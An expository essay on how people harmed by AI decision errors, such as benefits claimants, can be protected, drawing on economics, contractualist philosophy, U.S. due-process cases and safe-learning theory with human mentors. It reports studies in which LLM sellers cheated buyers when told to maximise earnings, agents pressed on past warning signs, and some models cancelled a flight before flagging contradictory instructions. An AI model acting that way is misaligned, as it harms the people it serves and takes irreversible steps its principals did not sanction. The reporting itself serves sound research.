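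An arbitrator who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly awards 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. Arbitrators are also paid only for the cases they hear, so they all have a reason to lean toward the side that remembers their rulings. Egan and colleagues estimate from a model of the system that investors would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. They attribute 40% of the difference to this general leaning, which even a well-informed investor can't avoid.

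The brokers in effect review the arbitrators, much as Radner's principal does, but the investors don't. Repeated dealings limit the errors that hurt the party keeping track of them. If a benefits agency scored an AI supplier only on money saved, even a strict quarterly review wouldn't protect claimants.

### When reputation protects a one-time party

Someone who deals with another party only once can still get some of this protection if other people learn of the error and are able to leave. A hotel guest who sees on her bill that she was overcharged $100 can post a complaint. If it drives away two guests who would each have brought in $60 of profit, the hotel loses more than it gained. A company whose model talks to millions of people has more at stake in each conversation than any one user does, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude is in a repeated game.

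People can't warn others about errors they don't notice, and such errors may be common when AI agents bargain for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting either Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Because Haiku tended to get worse prices both buying and selling, its users' losses would add up over further deals.

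Being unable to leave is just as serious a problem. An investor who hears about the tilt in arbitration can't easily avoid it, because nearly every broker uses the same arbitration clause. Benefits claimants can complain to one another, to journalists or to politicians, but they can't take their claims to a rival agency.

### AI agents that trade repeatedly

Information and the freedom to leave help only if somebody uses them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested whether AI agents do. In their markets, four copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, sold treatments to four other copies. Each buyer had a problem that was worth $10 to solve. Half of the problems were small and half were big, but only the sellers could tell which. A thorough treatment cost the seller $6 and always worked, while a cheap one cost $2 and solved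 only small problems. A buyer could also stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

When the agents met only once, sellers who were given no goal, or were told to maximise their own earnings, always intended to cheat, and nearly all the buyers stayed away. When the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, the sellers cut their prices and most buyers took part. Erlei and Meub let buyers recognise each seller from round to round in 15 of these markets and shuffled the sellers' labels in the other 15. They compared the results with those of human participants in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

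| Sellers | Big problems given the cheap treatment: sellers anonymous | Sellers recognisable | Buyer's income per round: sellers anonymous | Sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, told to maximise own earnings | 100% | 100% | $2.50 | $0.87 |
| AI, no stated goal | 99.8% | 86.7% | $1.61 | $2.87 |
| AI, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | $5.55 | $4.42 |
| AI, told to maximise joint earnings | 6.4% | 3.4% | $6.23 | $6.42 |
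| Humans | 73% | 64% | $1.21 | $0.94 |

Because the thorough treatment never failed, any failure proved that the seller had skimped. A buyer who recognised the seller could have gone elsewhere the next time. But the AI buyers chose mostly by price, and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them if the price was low enough. When sellers were purely self-interested, buyers who could recognise them earned barely half what they would have received by staying out of the market.

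Standard theory predicts little improvement from repeated dealings here, because everyone knew that the 16th round was the last. A seller had no reputation to protect in that round, and by the same reasoning none in the 15th or any earlier round. Human sellers nevertheless cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them. Among the AI sellers, a one-line instruction about goals made far more difference than repetition did, but those told to maximise joint earnings lost money on average.

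Newer models also make limited use of continuing relationships. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year and bargained with suppliers for stock. The models made 8,647 repeat purchases of an item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 showed no clear sign of pushing the price down as the year went on. A firm that sends an AI agent to deal with its suppliers can't assume that the agent will make use of past dealings, and may need to review those dealings itself.

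Where repetition does help the parties, it may harm other people. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) simulated pairs of competing sellers whose prices came from a simple learning algorithm. Some sellers faced the same rival throughout, and others got a new one at random intervals. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and did so in all twenty paired comparisons. In this main experiment, both sellers benefited from the stable relationship, but their customers paid higher prices. Prices rose about as much when the sellers couldn't see each other's prices, so fear of retaliation can't explain the effect. Results were mixed when language models set the prices directly.

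## The case for protecting the person on whom an error falls

Retraining and repeated dealings do little for a claimant whose benefits an agency has wrongly cut off. The agency can tell her that its AI system makes this mistake with 1% of claimants, down from 3% with caseworkers. But the caseworkers might have got her file right, in which case the change helped other people but harmed her.

Philosophers call the idea behind her complaint the separateness of persons. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. He argued that when one person suffers for the good of others, no larger being benefits overall. John Rawls had objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians, who favour whatever produces the most well-being in total,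 treat a whole society as if it were one person making such trade-offs. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's point that when two people sit side by side with equally bad toothaches, nobody feels twice the pain, even though you can say the room contains twice as much.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, holds that people should be able to justify their actions to each person affected. They should follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes two restrictions on rejecting a rule. People can object only to what the rule does to an individual, so they can't add their complaints together. It is also unreasonable to object to a burden if every alternative would put a much greater one on somebody else. Roughly, then,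 one looks for the strongest individual complaint against each option and picks the option where that complaint is weakest.

In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident leaves a worker, Jones, receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The annoyance of enough millions of viewers might add up to more than his pain, but no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so he should be rescued at once.

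The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose a company with 1,000 customers has to choose between two faulty billing systems. The first overcharges every customer by $10. The second bills 999 customers correctly and overcharges the last by $10,000. Either way, the customers lose $10,000 in total, or $10 on average, but the strongest individual complaint is about $10 under the first system and $10,000 under the second. Under Scanlon's test, the company should choose the first system, even if it overcharged each customer by $50 and they lost $50,000 in total.

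Someone who judges by averages can still support some protection for the person on whom an error falls. Economists often assume that halving a person's wealth does the same harm however rich the person is. If every customer has $20,000, then one customer losing $10,000 does as much harm as all thousand losing about $14 each. On that assumption, the company should spread the loss if doing so takes $10 from each customer, but not if it takes $50.

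Contractualism doesn't condemn the agency's AI system outright. The caseworkers ruined three times as many people, and when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, Scanlon decides by the number of people harmed. The claimant's complaint is much stronger if the agency had another option, such as keeping the system but hearing from claimants before stopping their payments. That might cost each taxpayer a few cents, which is a very weak complaint compared with losing an income.

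### Before the error and after it

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows what each customer would lose. Usually nobody knows this in advance, and contractualists disagree about how to judge a risk in that case. Some judge it afterwards (ex post), by the complaint of whoever turns out to be harmed. Others judge it beforehand (ex ante), by each person's prospects when the decision is made.

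If each customer has an equal chance of losing the $10,000, judging afterwards still favours a $50 overcharge for everyone. Judging beforehand favours the gamble, because a customer with $20,000 would pay only about $14 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half of it. This matches the earlier $14 because judging beforehand gives the same answer as a weighted average when everyone faces the same risk.

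In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends judging beforehand. In his main example, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger scores full health as 10, death as 0 and, for the sake of argument, life with one paralysed leg as 8.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected score for each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | 8 |
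| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying, and is otherwise unharmed | 9.99 |
| 3 | 1,000 children with a known genetic trait die, and the rest are unharmed | 0 for those children, 10 for the rest |

Someone judging by outcomes would choose Vaccine 1, since some child will almost certainly die with either of the others. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 because anyone acting purely for the sake of a single child would choose it, and this is true for each of the million children. If a child dies, the people who chose it can truthfully say that they did what was best for her given what they knew. They couldn't say this to the children certain to die under Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks that vaccine last. Scanlon originally judged risks by their outcomes, but later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article for the change.

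### Vaccines, roads and aircraft

Critics often object that contractualism would forbid vaccination and road traffic, since both will eventually kill somebody. The objection is weak for a vaccine against a deadly disease, because the people who would die without it have complaints as strong as those it kills, and there are usually far more of them. The objection is stronger for activities that benefit each person only modestly. Endörfer considers ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt, and any of the ten has a stronger complaint than a passenger who has to give up flying. James (2012) describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Judging complaints after the harm has occurred makes most public policy hard to justify,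 while judging them beforehand may be little different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Judging risks beforehand does justify allowing road traffic. Most people gain a great deal from roads in return for a small risk, so accepting that risk is in their interest even though traffic will kill some of them. The agency could make the same case if its AI system cut every claimant's risk of a wrongful decision from 3% to 1%. This is a better argument than Hicks's hope that today's losers will gain from later policies, because each claimant has already benefited from a lower risk.

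Judging by the risk people faced beforehand may still leave the loser with very little. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling debris. If Jeb's complaint is only about a one-in-a-million risk, Endörfer argues, he can claim compensation only for that risk, which is a tiny fraction of what an arm is worth. In the agency's case, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 would entitle a claimant to $10. Judging afterwards can justify full compensation. Endörfer thinks it is also less strict than its critics suppose, because a promise to compensate victims can make an activity acceptable, though it is harder to see how such a promise would help with an irreparable error. Suikkanen takes a middle position that counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they faced.

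### When the designers could have known

The defence of Vaccine 2 depends on what people knew. Frick considers a version of Vaccine 3 in which a very expensive test could identify the children who would die, and he thinks going ahead without testing would be permissible. Rüger replies with a case in which doctors have already run the test, but a computer failure erases the names. The vaccine will kill the same thousand children as before. But each child's prospects look as good as they do with Vaccine 2, so someone judging beforehand would have to accept it, and Rüger can't see why losing a list of names should make the vaccine acceptable.

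Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages slightly disfigured, each with a score of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected score of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. A contractualist who judges beforehand should therefore let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger objects that this sacrifices a life to save many people from a minor harm, which contractualists set out to avoid. He prefers to judge afterwards, with some amendments.

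In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) still assesses complaints before the harm occurs, but asks whether the victim's fate is already settled, not whether anyone can identify her. Suppose a dust cloud over California will kill the one resident, out of 40 million, who has a certain genetic trait. That person faces certain death and so has a full complaint, even if nobody knows who it is. If a truly random roulette wheel picks the victim instead, each resident faces only a one-in-40-million risk until it spins.

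Many AI errors are more like the genetic trait than the wheel, because the agency settles who will lose once it has chosen a fixed scoring model and collected the files. (An AI agent whose answers vary from run to run is closer to the wheel.) The agency may not know the names, but it can often find out which kinds of people are at risk.

Suppose 500 of the agency's 10,000 claimants have irregular earnings from several employers, and the system gets 10% of their files wrong, which is 50 errors. It makes another 50 among the other 9,500 claimants, a rate of about 0.5%. The overall error rate is still 1%, but if the caseworkers got 3% of every group wrong, the new system has raised the risk for those 500 people by seven percentage points. Going back to the caseworkers would raise everyone else's risk by only about 2.5 points. Even before anyone knows whose files will be wrong, the 500 now have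 the strongest complaint, and the agency can't tell them that the system was in their interest.

The agency could have discovered this at little expense by testing the system on past files with known answers. A typical sample of 4,000 would include about 200 from people with irregular earnings, and the system would get about 20 of those wrong, as many as among the other 3,800. If the agency never ran the trial, it could sincerely tell all its claimants that their risk had fallen to 1%. If we judged the system only by the risks known beforehand, we would reward this ignorance unless we held designers to what they could reasonably have found out. Frick's excuse for not testing the children was the expense, which hardly applies to an agency that already has the files. In this example, protecting the minority also lowers the average risk. If caseworkers handled the 500 files and the AI system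 handled the rest, the expected number of errors would fall from 100 to 65.

### Where the numbers come back

Protecting the individual can also mean that more people die. In another of Frick's examples, a mine can spend its money either on rescuing a trapped miner or on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%. Frick's contractualist theory judges the choice by each person's prospects beforehand, so it implies that the mine should rescue the trapped man, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty. Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far and must be combined with other principles, including concern for the total loss of life. Rüger asks what contractualism adds if people can set it aside whenever many lives are at stake.

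Judging afterwards has a different weakness, which matters when errors share a common cause. Steuwer imagines a gas with a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, but the wheel is certain to kill someone and the gas will almost certainly kill no one. Steuwer argues that unless complaints can be added together, someone judging afterwards must discount them all so heavily that releasing the gas becomes acceptable. A benefits agency that reasoned this way would worry more about a system sure to ruin one claimant than about one with a small chance of ruining them all. So although contractualism is a good guide to what the agency owes each claimant, the agency shouldn't rely on it to decide how much to spend on preventing a rare failure that hits everyone at once.

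### Hearings before the money stops

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a practical version of this dispute in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The city already gave recipients seven days to ask a senior official for a review and send in a written statement. They could also have a full hearing after the payments stopped, and would receive the missed payments if they won. But they couldn't appear before the official who made the decision, or question witnesses, until the payments had stopped.

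The Court ruled that the Constitution required a hearing first. Stopping aid during a dispute could deprive someone who was entitled to it of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to search for food and shelter would also make it harder for that person to challenge the decision, which was the main protection against the error. The hearing could be informal, but the claimant had to receive notice of the reasons and be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to give reasons based on the evidence. These requirements go further than checking a system's output. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that work on human oversight of AI usually centres on the official using the system instead of the person it judges.

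The Court accepted that hearings would cost money and that the city probably couldn't recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people even if they had obtained welfare by fraud. The majority preferred that error to leaving eligible people with nothing.

Six years later the Court came out the other way. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he could work again, and his payments ended without a hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority weighed three factors:

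- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

On the first, the majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, so a worker who lost them was likely to have other support. On the second, it thought a hearing would add little, because these decisions were usually based on written medical reports and the worker's representative could see the file and reply in writing. On the third, it said the government would have to pay for more hearings and for benefits to ineligible people while they waited, which might leave less money for people who deserved help.

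The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters cited the 58.6% of decisions that were reversed when appealed after an initial reconsideration. The government preferred a figure of 3.3%, the share of all terminations that were reversed, excluding those corrected at reconsideration, typically within two months. Including those raised the figure to 12.2%. The 3.3% figure is useful for assessing the whole programme, but less useful to a worker who needs a hearing to get his money back, which took more than a year.

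### The general run of cases

The majority wrote that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Eldridge may have been one of the exceptions. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan noted signs that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Brennan called it speculative to claim that such workers would suffer only a limited loss.

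Averaging harm over all cases can hide the large losses of people like Eldridge, as some invented figures show. Suppose a hearing costs $500 per case and lowers the chance of a wrongful termination by two percentage points. It is then worth holding if the average harm from a wrongful termination exceeds $25,000. If nine workers in ten would lose $5,000 and the tenth would lose a home, a harm of $150,000, the average is $19,500 and nobody gets a hearing. Yet for the worker who might lose a home, a hearing prevents an expected $3,000 of harm, six times its cost.

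The agency could avoid this by offering hearings only to the people with the most to lose. The majority pointed to a similar protection for some disabled workers. About 480,000 of the roughly two million also received a means-tested benefit, and that programme offered a hearing before stopping payments. But Eldridge's supporters pointed out that both programmes used the same definition of disability, so one mistaken finding that a worker was fit to work could end both benefits.

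### Setting a price on each kind of error

Courts also protect people through the standard of proof, which determines how sure a judge or jury must be before ruling against someone. In most civil cases in the United States, the claimant needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A state needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those two, before it permanently ends a parent's rights over a child.

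Justice John Marshall Harlan explained the difference in *In re Winship*, another case from 1970. In a civil suit over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful decision against someone does harm *a*, and a wrongful decision in their favour does harm *b*, the expected harm is lowest when the court rules against them only if the probability that they are liable or guilty exceeds:

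***a* / (*a* + *b*)**

When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is about 91%, though courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt.

A benefits agency could set its AI system's threshold in the same way. If 100 claimants each have an 80% chance of being ineligible, a system tuned only for accuracy would use a threshold of 50% and cut off all 100, about 20 of them wrongly. With a threshold of 91%, the agency would cut off none and pay about 80 people who aren't entitled to the money. The higher threshold leads to four times as many mistakes, but it does less than half the harm if cutting off an eligible person is ten times as bad as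 paying an ineligible one.

Giving one kind of error more weight is still a way of judging by averages, and it works only if the system's probabilities are about right. Even with a threshold of 91%, as many as 9% of the people the agency cuts off could be entitled to their benefits, and they would still need a hearing to prove it. Eldridge had a further disadvantage. The law required him to keep proving that he was disabled, so any doubt counted against him.

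## How a learning system can avoid mistakes that cannot be undone

A benefits agency that can't afford a hearing for every claimant would like its AI system to recognise the risky decisions and leave only those to people. A system that learns by trial and error can't easily do this, because it finds out that a decision is harmful by making it.

Most learning methods with proven guarantees rely on trial and error. The learner tries every option, records the results and gradually settles on whatever works best. It may lose a lot at first, but later successes can make up for this if the loss on any one step is limited. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much damage. Some models assume that a decision has no lasting effect on later situations. Others assume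 that the learner can always get back to where it was, or that someone regularly returns it to the start.

One irreparable error is enough to break such a guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that knows nothing about either action can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it cannot recover. Some guarantees avoid this problem by requiring only that the learner do as well as it still can. A learner stuck in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

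### Average risk and total risk

A learner can keep improving and still be almost certain to cause a disaster eventually. Suppose its chance of disaster on step t is 1/(100√t), which is 1% on the first step, 0.1% on the hundredth and 0.01% on the ten-thousandth.

| Steps | Average chance of disaster per step | Chance of getting through them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 14% |
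| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | about 2 in a billion |

The average risk per step falls toward zero, which is all that an ordinary guarantee requires. But the expected number of disasters, which is the average risk times the number of steps, rises from about 0.2 to 2 and then to 20. It grows with the square root of the number of steps, like the shortfall allowed by Christiano's low-stakes formula. To have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a disaster, the learner would need an average risk of about one in a million per step.

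### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell make survival the objective. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash. At each step, their system faces a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises it. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same.

The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The system's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. As the number of steps grows, this regret should fall to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the system asks for help. The system never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

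To learn from the mentor's answers, the system has to apply them to new situations. This depends on the assumption that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action for one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. In *Safe Learning*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would have to represent them as dissimilar.

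This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose a system faces a million cases spread evenly across a scale with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, with no pattern across sections. If the system asks the mentor 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. It will choose the risky action about 450,000 times, which leaves it about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any system is nearly sure to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero.

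They escape this result by assuming that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that isn't too complicated. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations to which the family's rules can assign every combination of two actions. The family "treat any spot above a certain size" has a VC dimension of one, because no cutoff treats the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger. The method works if the VC dimension is finite and the cases aren't concentrated on a few awkward points. (With a stricter measure of complexity, it works for any sequence of cases.)

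For two possible actions, the algorithm runs roughly as follows:

1. The system starts with a list of candidate rules and gives them equal weight.
2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the candidates that disagree.
3. On the other steps, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action that rule proposes.
4. Before acting, it searches its stored cases for a similar one in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores the case.
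5. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the search for a similar case limits the harm from each mistake to L times the set distance. If a system makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds at most a one-in-a-million risk, together they add at most 0.1% to the total risk. For longer runs, the designers choose a shorter distance so that the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

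If n numbers describe each situation, the added risk of catastrophe over a whole run of T steps is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. When n = 1, a run a thousand times as long has a tenth of the added risk. The system asks about 316 times as many questions, so the share of steps on which it asks one falls by about two thirds.

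### Getting something done as well

*Safe Learning* adds a reward for doing the job, because a surgical robot that avoids accidents by never operating is useless. It compares the system with a mentor who starts in the same place and lives with the consequences of their own decisions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the system ends up in Hell, the system does worse than the mentor on every step from then on.

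The safety method needs almost no change to meet this harder test. Because the system gets no information about its payoffs, its guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption. Under one such definition, any move away from the situations the mentor would have reached could count as a catastrophe. A system that avoids such moves stays and acts roughly as the mentor would, so it earns nearly as much. Plaut and colleagues show that its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its added risk, when they add up that risk over the steps.

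The shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), again leaving out logarithms. Cutting both to a tenth takes a run 10,000 times as long if one number describes each situation, a million times as long with two numbers, and 10²² times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of past cases could greatly reduce the number of questions.

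### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a system without a mentor. It has already learned a method that does well in familiar cases, and in each new case it either uses that method or abstains. Abstaining always scores zero. Using the method can gain at most one point but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows the further the case is from familiar ones.

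Under these rules, a system that always acts in its first case can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough. Caution also has limits, because a system that abstains may miss every benefit when all cases are far from familiar ones. Acting in those cases risks disaster, and no method can do well both when acting would be harmful and when it would be beneficial.

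Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of cases, so it grows only from 9.2 to 13.8 when the number rises from 10,000 to a million. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm on average, then abstains there permanently. If the cases are independent draws from a fixed population, the average shortfall goes to zero.

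As with retraining, the people in a bad cell are harmed, while what the system learns mostly benefits others. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, since any loss looks small after enough further cases, but a claimant who loses her flat doesn't have those further cases.

Abstaining can also do harm. A person already on benefits keeps her income while an agency puts off a decision to end them, but a first-time applicant may have nothing to live on while she waits.

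### Where to concentrate the checking

At an agency that followed this approach, staff would answer many questions when the system was new and fewer as it gained experience. Most of the later questions would concern unusual cases. Staff would also keep checking a small random sample of decisions, because a rule can be wrong about cases that look ordinary. If a new group of claimants arrived, the number of questions would rise again.

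However, the theory assumes that the mentor's rule never changes. After a change in benefits law, a file could closely resemble a stored case whose answer was now wrong, and the system would not ask for help. The agency would have to delete the affected cases and let the system collect new ones.

### Whether the mentor can be relied on

These guarantees compare the system with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is careless. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. A system that matched that mentor exactly would probably cause a catastrophe too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think the mentor should almost always be safe, and write that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

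The driverless taxi company Waymo uses remote staff in much this way. In January 2026 one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query to check whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the request for help led the car to commit a violation after it had stopped cautiously.

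A mentor also has to be free to answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The cars normally treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion. One mentor may be enough for thousands of systems when their requests are independent, but a common cause can make them all need help at the same time.

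### Whether the system knows when to ask

The algorithms also need a perfect measure of similarity, and current methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs are far from perfect. Many of them look for inputs that make a trained model uncertain or produce unusual patterns inside it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither sign shows whether an input is new. A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

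In one test by Li and colleagues, a model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks received pictures of dogs. A common detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The model's training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it treated them alike. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data didn't remove the underlying problem. A benefits system could have the same weakness if its training had never required it to distinguish a seasonal worker from someone who had stopped working.

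AI agents built on language models can ask questions, but they often don't ask the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from early 2026 on coding and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. The models could ask a simulated colleague for these facts. They completed 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. Training can improve this judgment. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, it got better at both asking and finishing tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

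An agent may notice a problem and still go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was fine to carry out, and the other contained a single change, such as conflicting evidence, that made it wrong to go ahead. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending a payment, than with tasks that only asked for information. When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of failures occurred after the model had seen the warning sign. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

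A separate controller could hold an agent back in such cases. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built one that chooses whether to ask the user, look something up, act reversibly or act irreversibly. To train it, they saved simulated tasks at 1,036 points and tried every permitted option from each one. This was safe because they could restore the saved state afterwards. The controller raised a small model's overall test score by up to 0.0575, a modest gain. It gives an unauthorised irreversible action a fixed penalty, so a large enough expected benefit can still outweigh it.

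### One person among many

In the mentor model, a catastrophe ends the run, and nothing afterwards counts. This suits a disaster that would destroy the whole enterprise, but an agency that ruins one claimant goes on to the next. If the agency counted the ruin of any claimant as the catastrophe, a system with a 1% risk for each of 10,000 claimants would almost certainly fail. A system with a 0.1% risk would still have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of ruining nobody. The two systems look almost equally bad by this measure, though the first ruins about 100 people and the second about 10.

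*Safe Learning* includes an alternative that suits the agency better. It adds up the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival, and Plaut and colleagues describe the result as the "total amount of irreversible damage". If each claimant is one step, this total is the expected number of people the system ruins beyond those the mentor would have ruined. Under the theory's assumptions, the total falls toward zero as the number of claimants grows, which is a much stronger guarantee than a low error rate.

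The choice of mentor matters even more here, because a system that imitated the agency's caseworkers perfectly would copy their 3% error rate. The agency would need a better mentor, perhaps an official with time to hear from the claimant.

The similarity assumption limits how much risk the system can add for each person, though a claimant can't learn her own risk from a low total. When the system decides without the mentor, it has a stored case within the set distance of hers, so it adds at most L times that distance to the risk she would have faced with the mentor. The agency could set the distance based on the risk it is willing to impose on one person.

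This could require many human decisions. Suppose three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each claimant, and L is 0.1. With a distance of 0.1, the system adds at most one percentage point to anyone's risk, and roughly 1,000 stored cases would cover every kind of claimant. Reducing the limit to a tenth of a point requires a distance of 0.01 and roughly a million stored cases, a hundred times the number of claimants. In the worst case, the agency would have to ask a person about nearly every claimant. Real claimants are more alike than this worst case assumes, so the agency could probably leave many common cases to the system. A person would more often decide the cases of people with unusual circumstances, such as irregular earnings from several employers.

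## Whether AI systems make the same mistakes about the same people

A claimant with irregular earnings may lose a benefit because one agency's AI system misreads her file. She can still get a different benefit, a loan or a job if other organisations' systems read it correctly, but she may be refused all of them if those systems misread it too.

### How often models share a mistake

Most researchers who study this give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

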